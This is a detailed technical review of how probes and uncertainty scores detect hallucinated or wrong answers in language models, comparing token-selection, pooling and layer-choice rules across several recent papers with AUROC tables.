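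MATH solutions contain no entities to mark, so Obeso and colleagues gave each response the score of its highest-scoring token. The entropy detector therefore depended entirely on the most uncertain token. It performed worse than the probe on both models, but the probe had the advantages of using hidden states and picking its own token.

Taking the maximum lets a system stop the model mid-response, as soon as one token crosses a threshold. But each additional entity is another chance for a false alarm. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe caught 59% to 65% of the false entities in LongFact. If false alarms were independent, a response with ten supported entities would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A response can also be wrong without containing a false entity, if it links real people and places incorrectly.

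### The last token and the end of the first sentence

Choosing a token by position avoids having to find answers and entities. The last token is the usual choice because it can attend to everything before it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* that this access is also a weakness when the model keeps writing after it has answered.

Answers could be at most 30 tokens long. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually answered in one sentence and stopped, but LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct often continued to the limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station was, it named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated the claim until it reached the limit. In other cases it changed the subject or contradicted itself. In all these cases, the last token's hidden state partly reflects the continuation rather than the answer.

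Their remedy, first-sentence truncation, probes the last token of the first sentence. Simple rules find the first full stop, skipping those in decimals, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr." The table gives AUROCs averaged over five question-answering datasets. Predictive entropy measures uncertainty across ten sampled answers, and the two probes differ only in how the researchers chose the layer.

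| Detector | LLaMA, full response | LLaMA, first sentence | Mistral, full response | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Probe, layer with lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Probe, layer chosen by intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

Truncation raises the AUROC of probes by 0.150 on LLaMA, but by only about 0.02 on Mistral, whose responses are rarely longer than a sentence. So the last token works well if the response ends soon after the answer.

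The rule assumes that the answer comes first, which isn't true in one of Wang, Cao and colleagues' examples. LLaMA was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. Its response began with "No.", then stated that both were American and concluded that the answer was yes. Truncation would probe the full stop after "No", before the correction.

Wang, Cao and colleagues object to using exact-answer tokens because finding them requires the reference answer. The extraction test on TriviaQA suggests that a model can usually find them without it, so the extra computation is a better objection. The researchers also dismiss mean pooling, citing earlier work on causal attention, in which early tokens can't draw on later ones.

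### Choosing the layer

Zhou and colleagues had no principled way to choose a layer. The usual solution is to keep the layer with the lowest validation loss, which requires training a probe at every layer. Wang, Cao and colleagues propose a method that chooses the layer without labels, although training the probe still requires labels.

Their method uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. To estimate it at one layer, they take one hidden state per response and find its two nearest neighbours among the other responses. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the intrinsic dimension is D, then

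P(μ > x) = x^(−D), for x ≥ 1

The median ratio falls from 1.41 when D = 2 to 1.035 when D = 20, because in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away. The spread of the measured ratios therefore gives an estimate of D.

The intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers and again, often higher, near the output. Wang, Cao and colleagues suspect that the first peak reflects meaning and the second reflects the wording of the next token. They choose the first peak, but skip it if the dimension then rises at every step over the next w layers and ends up higher than the peak. They call the chosen peak the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension, or FEPoID.

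Suppose w is 3 and nine successive layers have dimensions of 8, 11, 10, 12, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 18. The peak of 11 doesn't count because the dimension then climbs from 10 to 14. The rule picks the fifth layer, where the dimension peaks at 14, even though the ninth layer has the highest value.

Choosing the layer with the highest dimension instead lowered the AUROC on LLaMA from 0.725 to 0.684 without truncation. But FEPoID's gain over validation loss was at most 0.007 in the table above, and on a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, choosing by validation loss did slightly better. FEPoID was more clearly ahead at detecting faulty summaries, scoring 0.608 against 0.591 on LLaMA and 0.771 against 0.712 on Mistral. It also takes about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, compared with 30 for validation loss, though the difference is probably too small to matter to most people.

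For short factual answers, the choice of token mattered far more than the choice between these two layer rules, at least on the model that kept writing.

### The end of a worked solution

When a model reasons before answering, the answer comes last, so the end of the first sentence is the wrong place to take hidden states from. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with LLaMA-3.1 8B on mathematics problems. Its detector, LiLaVe, uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small trees.

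They first trained a separate classifier for each of the first 32 and last 32 tokens at five layers. The final tokens were the most informative. Classifiers for the first few tokens still performed well above chance, especially on competition problems, which may reflect how hard the problem was. They found no clear difference between the layers, even though one of the five was halfway through the model.

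LiLaVe therefore scores the last 16 tokens at all five layers and averages the 80 scores. Averaging worked better than taking the minimum or the maximum. Because decision trees aren't linear, averaging the scores isn't equivalent to averaging the hidden states and then scoring the result.

LiLaVe's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.93 on five sets of problems. The log-probability of the final tokens reached 0.63 to 0.81, even though Piotrowski and colleagues chose the number of tokens that gave this baseline its best AUROC on each set. LiLaVe also performed almost as well as two full-size language models trained to judge solutions, using 5,000 training responses per dataset compared with more than 250,000 for those models.

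The last 16 tokens of a worked solution usually include the final answer, and so does the first sentence of a short reply. Both position rules can be seen as simple ways to select tokens near the exact answer, and each fails when the response has a different format.

### Averaging every token

The simplest alternative is to keep all the tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung compare mean and last-token pooling most directly, but they measure how well the pooled vectors capture meaning, not how well they detect errors.

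In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was given 1,024 image captions and asked to imagine each scene, generating 128 tokens per caption. Pooling the final-layer hidden states of those tokens gave one vector, uᵢ, for each caption. The product uᵢ·uⱼ measures how similar the vectors for captions i and j are. An image model gives a corresponding similarity for the two pictures, and alignment measures how closely the two sets of similarities agree.

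Averaging more tokens increased alignment, and the mean of all 128 did better than any single token, attention pooling or max pooling. Mixing the beginning, middle and end of a response worked better than using any one of them, which suggests that the parts contain different information. Averaging didn't help with prompt tokens, where the mean reached 0.184, compared with 0.410 for generated tokens. The earlier work that Wang, Cao and colleagues cite against mean pooling may therefore not apply to generated responses.

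This is a reason to include mean pooling in every comparison, but not evidence that it would perform best. Wang, Isola and Cheung point out that alignment describes a whole set of examples and doesn't show whether any specific response is correct. If a model describes the right power station but puts it in the wrong country, the pooled vector may still be close to those of similar scenes. A detector must detect that one wrong detail, which averaging over 128 tokens could dilute.

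### Transfer between datasets

A trained probe may fail on questions unlike those in its training data, regardless of which tokens it uses. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely outperformed the best logit-based baseline, the lowest logit within the exact answer. The above-chance AUROCs therefore may not reflect a general signal of truth.

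Even the original AUROCs overstated how useful the probes would be in practice. If a probe ranked wrong answers above right ones and had an AUROC of 0.3, Orgad and colleagues counted it as 0.7. They reasoned that the signal was there but reversed, but someone using the detector on new questions wouldn't know to reverse it.

Transfer worked better between datasets that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. LiLaVe fits this pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues describe its transfer between datasets as excellent, but all of their datasets are mathematical. After training on school mathematics problems, LiLaVe had an AUROC of 0.86 on new problems from the same dataset, 0.84 on variations generated from templates and 0.78 on harder variations.

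The entity probes are the main exception. Obeso and colleagues trained them on factual text, yet they beat token entropy on mathematics for both models. This may be because they were trained on about 25,000 responses by five models on many subjects. On short answers, probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short ones. In the other direction, the gap was about 0.10. Short trivia questions are easy to label, but they seem to be poor training data for detecting errors in long text.

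### What each rule needs

All these rules fix the choice of tokens in advance. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead trains the token selection together with the detector. The table compares what each fixed rule requires, with selection by uncertainty in the first row.

| Tokens | Training labels | Second model | Logits | Part of the response needed |
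|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or least uncertain | One per response | No | Yes | All of it, to rank the tokens |
| Exact answer | One per response | Usually, to find the answer | No | Up to the end of the answer |
| Entities | One per entity | Only to label the training data | No | Any part, as the model writes |
| Last token | One per response | No | No | All of it |
| End of first sentence | One per response | No | No | The first sentence |
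| Last 16 tokens | One per response | No | No | All of it |
| Mean of all tokens | One per response | No | No | All of it |

In these experiments, only Zhou and colleagues probed the hidden states of tokens chosen by uncertainty as well as those of the exact answer and the last token, and the responses they used were probably too short for a fair test. The other experiments compare probes with uncertainty scores, so a probe's advantage could come from using hidden states rather than from the choice of tokens.

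A fairer comparison would train the same classifier on long responses. It would include the two controls missing from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, random tokens and the mean of all tokens, and also test the end of the first sentence. A simpler check would be to count how often the most uncertain tokens in Obeso and colleagues' labelled responses fall inside false entities. If they do so no more often than random tokens, uncertainty doesn't help locate the errors.

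## Letting the detector learn which tokens matter

HaMI, the detector from Niu, Haddadi and Pang's *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, learns to score every token and assesses the response by its highest-scoring tokens. It still uses uncertainty, but to modify the hidden states rather than to select them.

### One label for a bag of tokens

HaMI uses multiple instance learning, a way to train on labels that belong to groups rather than to the items in them. Suppose several people each carry a bunch of keys, and you know only which bunches open a certain door. You can often work out which key fits, because it is on every bunch that opens the door and on none of the others.

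Here the response is the group, called a bag, and its tokens are the items. The method assumes that a true response contains no bad tokens and that a false one contains at least a few. This assumption suits a false name in an otherwise accurate sentence, but is less suited to hidden states, which can contain signs of an error before the model has written it. HaMI can still pick any token whose hidden state separates false responses from true ones.

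### Training the selection and the classifier together

A small network f turns each hidden state into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "probably false". For a response of l tokens, HaMI averages the k highest scores, with

k = ⌊0.1 · l⌋ + 1

A five-token response is therefore judged by one token and a 25-token response by three. The main part of the training loss compares a false response with a true one:

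loss = 1 − s⁺ + s⁻

Here s⁺ is the average of the top k scores in the false response, and s⁻ is the same average for the true response. Suppose the tokens of "The capital is Sydney." score 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, and those of "The capital is Canberra." score 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. With k = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6. The next update raises the score of "Sydney" and lowers the score of "Canberra", the token in the true response that looks most like an error.

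The network selects tokens by its current scores, which change with each update, so it learns the selection and the classifier together. At first the selection is more or less arbitrary. Training then raises the scores of features found mostly in false responses. It raises and lowers the scores of features equally common in true and false responses, such as the start of a name, about equally often. Labels don't correct a ranking by EU, so a harmless but uncertain token stays selected however many labelled examples there are.

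A second term, (f(hᵢ) − f(hᵢ₋₁))², penalises differences between neighbouring tokens. Niu and colleagues add it to the loss at full weight but don't say whether they sum or average it over the response. If they sum it, a one-token peak from 0 to 1 and back adds 2 to the loss, while it lowers the main loss by at most 1. Spreading the rise and the fall over ten tokens each would add only 0.2. This might explain why the selected tokens are sometimes next to the exact answer instead of on it.

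### Scaling the hidden states by uncertainty

The second part of HaMI multiplies each hidden state by a factor before the network scores it:

h′ = (1 + λP) · h

The constant λ is 1 by default, and P comes from one of three levels.

| Level | P | Extra generations |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Probability of the generated token | None |
| Sentence | Average surprisal over the response | None |
| Meaning | Share of sampled answers with the same meaning as this one | Several (six per question in the tests) |

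Niu and colleagues call all three "uncertainty", although the first and third are high when the model is confident. If five of six sampled answers agree with the response, the method multiplies all the response's hidden states by 1.83. If the response agrees with no other sample, the factor is 1.17. The sentence and meaning levels use the same factor for every token in a response, so they don't directly favour any one token.

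Sampling the answers and comparing their meanings took about 7.6 seconds per question with LLaMA-3.1 8B and 46.1 seconds with LLaMA-3.3 70B, so the detector loses the speed that is a probe's main practical advantage over sampling.

### What the selection adds

Niu and colleagues tested three models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and BioASQ (biomedical questions), all without supporting documents. They trained on about 1,900 responses per dataset, tested on about 400, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four datasets. The last-token probe is Azaria and Mitchell's.

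| Detector | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B | LLaMA-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.687 | 0.676 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| Last-token probe | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.770 |
| HaMI without scaling | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.814 |
| HaMI scaled by meaning | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.834 |

Without scaling, HaMI beats the last-token probe by only 0.010 and 0.015 AUROC on the two smaller models. An AUROC from 400 responses has a standard error of about 0.02, and averaging over four datasets roughly halves it, so these differences could be noise. The 0.044 advantage on the largest model is less likely to be noise.

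The ablations remove or replace one part of the method at a time. They cover TriviaQA and SQuAD with the two smaller models, and the results here are averages over the four combinations of dataset and model. The versions with a fixed token presumably use the same scaling as the full method.

| Tokens | Scaling | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 0.833 |
| Learned | Token probability | 0.837 |
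| Learned | Average surprisal | 0.847 |
| Learned | Agreement in meaning | 0.866 |
| Last | Agreement in meaning | 0.848 |
| First | Agreement in meaning | 0.817 |

Sampling more answers adds 0.033, while learning which tokens to use adds 0.018 over using only the last one. Token probability adds almost nothing, so uncertainty at individual tokens, at least in this form, seems to help little once the detector selects tokens itself.

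Niu and colleagues also claim that HaMI becomes more effective as responses get longer. But the average response lengths in these four combinations range only from 10 to 17.5 tokens, and the gains over using the last token show no clear trend. From the shortest to the longest, they are 0.007, 0.030, 0.012 and 0.022. The value of k made little difference, though at these lengths the settings they tried amount to one to four tokens.

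### Comparison with the plain mean

Niu and colleagues left out mean pooling. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) included it and retested HaMI on the same models and datasets with new responses. Every detector used these same responses, with the same labels and data splits.

They also tested element-wise max pooling on 256 learned features per token, which amounts to a learned selection without a single ranking. These are the AUROCs, again averaged over the four datasets:

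| Detector | LLaMA-3.1 8B | Mistral-Nemo 12B | LLaMA-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe (Orgad and colleagues' classifier) | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
| HaMI without scaling | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Mean pooling | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| HaMI scaled by meaning | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Max pooling | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

Without scaling, HaMI's learned choice of tokens did worse on these short answers than averaging all tokens in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The mean in this table is over learned features, but averaging the raw hidden states first changed its AUROC by at most 0.002. One reason for HaMI's worse results may be that it uses only one token when a response has fewer than ten, as many did here.

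Max pooling beat the mean in all 12 combinations when applied to features the network had learned, with average gains of 0.015 to 0.021 depending on the model. When Fujikawa and Sato applied it to the raw hidden states, it did worse than the mean in nine of the 12. The comparison with HaMI may be slightly unfair, because max pooling is their own proposal. They say they gave it the same tuning budget as the mean, but don't say whether HaMI got the same budget.

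*HALT* (2026) compares pooling rules in a detector that uses log-probabilities instead of hidden states. Keeping the top 15% of positions scored 1.8 points higher than mean pooling and 2.4 higher than max pooling, but only 0.6 higher than learned attention weights. Max pooling was the worst rule in this comparison, although it was the best in Fujikawa and Sato's experiment, so how well a pooling rule works seems to depend heavily on what it pools.

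### Longer responses

Fujikawa and Sato also used LongFact, whose prompts ask for long factual answers. They set limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens and asked the models for answers of a matching length.

| Detector | 8B, 256 | 8B, 1,024 | 12B, 256 | 12B, 1,024 | 70B, 256 | 70B, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.720 |
| HaMI without scaling | 0.683 | 0.818 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.783 |
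| Mean pooling | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Max pooling | 0.781 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

Relying on the last token is clearly a mistake here, since HaMI beats it in all six columns. But the mean beats HaMI in four of them. The best case for learned selection is max pooling on the 12B model, where it leads the mean by 0.081 and 0.121. Scaling by meaning changed HaMI's AUROC by less than 0.01, perhaps because two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing.

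The labels are less reliable than those for the short answers. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini judged the responses from its own knowledge. At the 1,024-token limit, the 70B model's training data contained only 35 false responses and its test data only 75. With so few false responses, the standard error is at least 0.03, which makes the last column hard to interpret.

### Why scaling helps

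Fujikawa and Sato also worked out why multiplying the hidden states improves HaMI. Write p for λP. As long as scaling doesn't switch any of the network's units on or off, it changes a token's score before the sigmoid from z to

z′ = z − pC

where C measures how sensitive the score is to scaling. In the trained networks, C was positive on average, so scaling lowered the scores. Both P and C were larger for true responses, so their scores fell further.

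Suppose P = 0.9 and C = 2 for a typical true response, and P = 0.4 and C = 1.5 for a typical false one. With λ = 1, the true response's score falls by 1.8 and the false one's by 0.6, which widens the gap between them by 1.2.

Under their theorem, the average margin, meaning how far scores lie on the correct side of zero, grows when the ratio of true to false responses exceeds 1/γ. Here γ is the average of P · C for true responses divided by the average for false ones. The measured values of 1/γ were between 0.38 and 0.51, and every short-answer dataset met the condition. For AUROC, γ itself matters more than this condition, because AUROC, unlike the margin, doesn't depend on where zero is. The gap between the average scores of true and false responses widens whenever γ is above 1, whatever the proportion of each.

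### Measuring how a token changes across layers

In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the detector on how much each token's hidden state varies from layer to layer, a method they call SIVR. An earlier method assumed that correct answers come with larger steps between successive layers and smaller changes of angle, but Srey and colleagues found that this pattern differed between models. SIVR assumes only that the variation is informative, and learns from labelled examples what high variation means.

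It computes three numbers per token. Circular variance measures the spread in direction:

c = 1 − ‖average of ĥ₀, ĥ₁, …, ĥ_L‖

Here ĥ₀ is the token's input vector and ĥ₁ to ĥ_L are its hidden states at the L layers, all rescaled to length 1. If they all point the same way, c is 0. Two vectors at right angles give 0.29. Generalised variance also takes length into account:

v = log det(Σ + αI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the unscaled vectors, and its determinant corresponds roughly to the volume they spread over. A 32-layer model gives only 33 vectors in thousands of dimensions, so most directions have no variance and the determinant would be zero without the small constant α. The third number is token entropy.

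A small transformer then reads the tokens in order and predicts whether the response is wrong. It can learn to give some tokens more weight without an explicit selection step. Srey and colleagues give the example "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country" (Praia is the capital of Cape Verde). The generalised variance starts high, settles and then jumps at "Portugal", a pattern that an average would hide.

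The full version also uses hidden states, compressed to ten numbers per token by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Over three models and twelve datasets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.795, against 0.764 for the best competing method, a probe on attention weights and token probabilities. Srey and colleagues didn't test mean pooling on the same inputs, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from reading the tokens in sequence.

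### Fitting one dataset

A detector that learns which tokens to use can also learn error patterns specific to one dataset. Srey and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, using Ministral 8B and seven datasets of trivia, science, medical, mathematics and common-sense questions. The middle column shows results for training and testing on the same dataset. The last row shows results for ordinary entropy, which needs no training, taken from their main results for the same model and datasets.

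| Input for each token | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed hidden state (10 numbers) | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| Two spread measures and entropy | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| All 13 numbers (full SIVR) | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| Entropy alone, untrained | 0.644 | 0.644 |

In transfer, the detector using hidden states alone fell to chance, and adding hidden states to the three numbers made performance slightly worse. Srey and colleagues attribute this to the size of hidden states, which makes it easier to fit details of one task. But these results appear to come from the version compressed to ten numbers, because both average 0.712 on the original datasets. Ten is not many more than three, so the content of hidden states may matter more than their size.

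The spread measures transferred better, as Srey and colleagues claim, but on unfamiliar questions none of the trained detectors did as well as entropy alone. Someone without labelled examples similar to the questions they care about may therefore get better predictions from entropy than from a trained detector.

HaMI's transfer results look much better. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.045 on a new dataset, and it beat the last-token probe by 0.07 to 0.09. But all four datasets consist of short factual questions, so transfer between them is easier than transfer from trivia to mathematics. These results also come from the version scaled by agreement between samples, a signal that doesn't depend on the training set. Testing the unscaled version would show how well the learned selection transfers on its own.

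*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* compares learned attention over a response's tokens with attention over the model's layers. Attention over tokens did slightly better on the dataset used for training and clearly worse on a different one. A fixed rule, such as taking the last token or averaging all of them, can't overfit its choice of tokens because it doesn't learn that choice from data.

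Learned selection may not need many labelled examples. Srey and colleagues found that SIVR's results were still satisfactory with 128 training examples, though more data helped.

### Inspecting what the detector learned

The tokens HaMI selects are easy to inspect, because its score for a response is the average of their scores. Niu and colleagues show one false and one true response in which the highest-scoring tokens lie on or near the answer. They don't compare the selected tokens with errors that people have marked, though RAGTruth's marked spans would allow it.

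Finding the tokens behind a SIVR verdict takes an extra step. Srey and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Some of the failures they found are unsurprising for a detector that has to learn which tokens matter. A model answered "The Mikado" when asked which Gilbert and Sullivan operetta has the subtitle "The Witches Curse" (it is *Ruddigore*), and SIVR put the probability of an error at only 0.25 because it had focused on a special token instead of the title. In a medical question, SIVR did pick out the wrong final answer, "D", but contributions from unimportant words such as "let's consider" dominated the response's overall score.

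SIVR's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.99 for the longest responses and 0.85 for the shortest. Srey and colleagues suggest that signs of an error are clearer in longer text. But the prompt asked for only the final answer, so the longest responses may have been unusual. The test set also had only about 200 responses, which leaves few in each length group. The medical failure suggests that length can also make errors harder to detect, because a longer response contains more words that can obscure the one that matters.

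## Weighting by uncertainty within long reasoning

A plain average over the thousands of tokens in a long chain of reasoning can make an error hard to detect. Suppose an error shifts the probe's score, β·h + b, by 1 at each of 20 tokens, and every token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over a 100-token response gives a shift of 0.2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, for an AUROC of 0.76. Over 4,000 tokens, the shift falls to 0.005 but the standard deviation falls only to 0.03, and the AUROC drops to 0.54.

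Selecting uncertain tokens could avoid this dilution. But a long response also contains many more harmless uncertain tokens, since high-entropy tokens in reasoning are often connecting words such as "however". A label for the whole response is also less informative when the response is long, because a model can make a mistake halfway through, correct it and still give the right answer.

### Labels for each step

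One way to avoid both problems is to split the reasoning into steps and pool each step separately. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treating each sentence as a step. They call the method streaming because it scores the reasoning while the model is still writing.

The paper reports more than 10,000 reasoning traces, but its dataset table lists 9,900 questions and about 8,200 usable traces, with 202,000 steps in total. The traces averaged 18 to 32 sentences, depending on the model, so most were probably hundreds of tokens long rather than thousands.

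Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every step two labels. The step label records whether that sentence introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix label records whether the reasoning so far is wrong overall. After an error, the prefix label stays "wrong" until a later sentence corrects the error and returns the label to "correct", even if the sentences in between contain no new errors.

Claude was told whether the final answer was right when it labelled the steps, and the last prefix label had to agree with that verdict. Lu and colleagues discarded traces that broke this rule, and experts who reviewed 5% of the rest agreed with over 96% of the labels. But an annotator told that an answer is wrong may look harder for mistakes, so the step labels may partly reflect the final answer.

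The reference answers can also be wrong. In one of the two traces that Lu and colleagues present in detail, the model works on a puzzle about five golfers. The puzzle states that Mya finished second-to-last, and the model picks that option, though its reasoning is confused. The reference answer is Dan, so the trace counts as a failure.

### Two defects of averaging

Lu and colleagues object to averaging over all the tokens so far because new steps barely change the average once the reasoning is long. A step's share of the average is its token count divided by the total so far, including the step itself. A 25-token sentence has a 25% share after 75 earlier tokens, but only 2.5% after 975.

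Their other objection applies within a single step. They approximate each hidden state as a running total, in which every token adds a contribution uₖ to what came before. The plain mean over the L tokens of a step is then

Σₖ (1 − (k − 1)/L) · uₖ

In a four-token step, the contributions have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the mean gives the least weight to whatever the last token added. Lu and colleagues therefore pool only the current step and give later tokens more weight:

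wⱼ ∝ exp((j − 1)/(L − 1))

The last token always gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of the first, which is a mild correction to a plain mean. In a 25-token step, the weights rise from 0.023 to 0.063, while a plain mean gives every token 0.04.

If the running total were an accurate description, the last token's hidden state would contain every contribution at full weight, and using it alone would work better than position weighting. It did worse in their tests, so the running-total approximation can't be the whole explanation.

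### One step under each rule

Lu and colleagues also tried three rules based on uncertainty. The first weights each token by the softmax of its surprisal, so the weight is inversely proportional to the token's probability. The second keeps only the least probable token. The third applies the surprisal weights to the five least probable tokens and drops the others.

Suppose a model writes "Hence x = 12" when x is 11. The table gives made-up probabilities and the weight of each token under each rule. The step has only four tokens, so keeping the five least probable would be the same as surprisal weighting, and the table uses the two least probable instead. In the last column, a higher score means the step is more likely to be wrong.

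| Token | Probability | Plain mean | Surprisal | Lowest only | Two lowest | Position | Token's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hence | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | −1 |
| x | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −1 |
| = | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 3 |
| Score of the step | | 0.25 | −0.30 | −1 | −1 | 0.82 | |

Position weighting works best here because the error is at the end and the model gave it a fairly high probability. If "12" had a probability of 0.1, its surprisal weight would rise to 0.54 and the step would score 1.22, higher than under position weighting. The method also rescales the pooled vector to length 1 before classifying it, which the example leaves out.

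Surprisal weighting can be nearly as selective as keeping only one token. If a step has 24 tokens that are almost certain and one with a probability of 0.01, that one token gets 100/124, or 81%, of the weight.

### How the rules scored

The main comparison is between position weighting within the current step and the mean of all tokens so far. Lu and colleagues also retrained Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, in a version that averages over all tokens. These are the AUROCs for the step labels:

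| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.828 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Mean of all tokens so far | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| Position-weighted, current step | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

The new rule gains 0.056 on Llama, 0.058 on Qwen and 0.029 on DeepSeek. However, it differs from the global mean in both its weights and the tokens it includes. Whatever the weights, a label about one sentence should be easier to predict from that sentence than from everything before it.

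The uncertainty-based rules appear in an appendix, for Llama only:

| Input to the probe | Chosen or weighted by uncertainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Position-weighted tokens | No | 0.878 |
| Surprisal-weighted tokens | Yes | 0.866 |
| Element-wise maximum | No | 0.862 |
| Five least probable tokens | Yes | 0.860 |
| Last token of the step | No | 0.855 |
| Least probable token | Yes | 0.837 |
| Mean of all tokens so far | No | 0.823 |
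| 32 statistics of the token probabilities | No hidden states | 0.747 |

Among the uncertainty-based rules, AUROC rises as the rule keeps more tokens, from 0.837 for one token to 0.860 for five and 0.866 for all. The least probable token does worse than the last token, just as the token with the most extreme EU did worse than EOS for two of Zhou and colleagues' three models. These results suggest that a single false name or faulty connective often doesn't come with the sharp drop in probability that Lu and colleagues had hoped for.

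Surprisal weighting is only 0.012 behind position weighting. The position-weighted result has a reported spread of ±0.016 and the others have no reported spread, so the order of the top few rules could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

The most useful comparison for surprisal weighting would be with the plain mean of the current step. Lu and colleagues tested that mean but show it only in a chart of early, middle and late steps, so there is no overall figure to compare with surprisal weighting's 0.866. Every rule that pools hidden states within the step, including the one that uses only the least probable token, beats the global mean, which suggests that much of the gain comes from ignoring earlier steps. Without an overall figure for the plain mean, we can't tell whether surprisal weights add to that gain.

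The last row of the table is more favorable to probing. The 32 statistics summarize the probabilities in a step, including their mean, minimum, quantiles and largest jump, yet they score 0.090 lower than the hidden state of one poorly chosen token. The content of a hidden state matters far more here than how uncertain the model was.

Every rule did worse on late steps. The AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of a trace to 0.82 in the last. Dilution by earlier tokens can't fully explain the drop, because the rules that use only the current step declined too. Lu and colleagues suggest that errors become harder to separate from normal steps as both draw on a growing shared context.

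### From steps to the final answer

These results don't measure whether the probe can predict a correct final answer. To predict that, Lu and colleagues trained another probe on the prefix labels and read its score at the last step. This probe takes the same position-weighted vector and the step probe's score as input, and training penalises it for failing to flag a problem when the step probe detects an error.

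This prefix probe had an AUROC of 0.727 on Llama, 0.811 on Qwen and 0.922 on DeepSeek, compared with 0.611, 0.787 and 0.913 for the global mean. On Llama, wrong answers were much harder to detect than wrong steps, where the separate step probe scored 0.878. The prefix probe classified 78% of Llama's final answers correctly, compared with about 73% for always predicting "wrong". The gain over the global mean can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the two probes also differed in inputs and training. Lu and colleagues report no final-answer results for the uncertainty-based rules.

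The prefix score can also be slow to recover after a model makes errors. In one trace, a model was asked when the philosopher who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. It made false claims about Descartes's birthplace, and the score rose from 0.22 to 0.88. The model then returned to the question and gave the right dates, but after eight correct steps the score was still 0.71. Lu and colleagues present this as a successful recovery, but at their threshold of 0.5 the detector would reject a correct answer.

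### Hidden states and the visible text

A probe on hidden states may detect only what a reader could learn from the same text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this early in the reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. It answered synthetic logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown".

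Kirin's probe used a plain mean of the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. A detector written before the data existed removed responses that stated an answer within those 48 tokens. Of the 412 test responses left, 45 were wrong.

| Predictor | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Mean and lowest log-probability | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | Text | 0.552 |
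| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.641 |
| Probe | Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Text | 0.770 |

Token confidence barely beats chance, even though it includes the log-probability of the least probable token, which lowest-probability pooling uses to choose its token. The probe on the hidden states does much better, but so does DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned as a text classifier. The difference between DeBERTa and the probe is well within the margin of error.

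DeBERTa's result depends on how the responses are labelled, though. Some responses give more than one final answer. When Kirin labelled each response by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. Only 29 wrong responses remained in that test.

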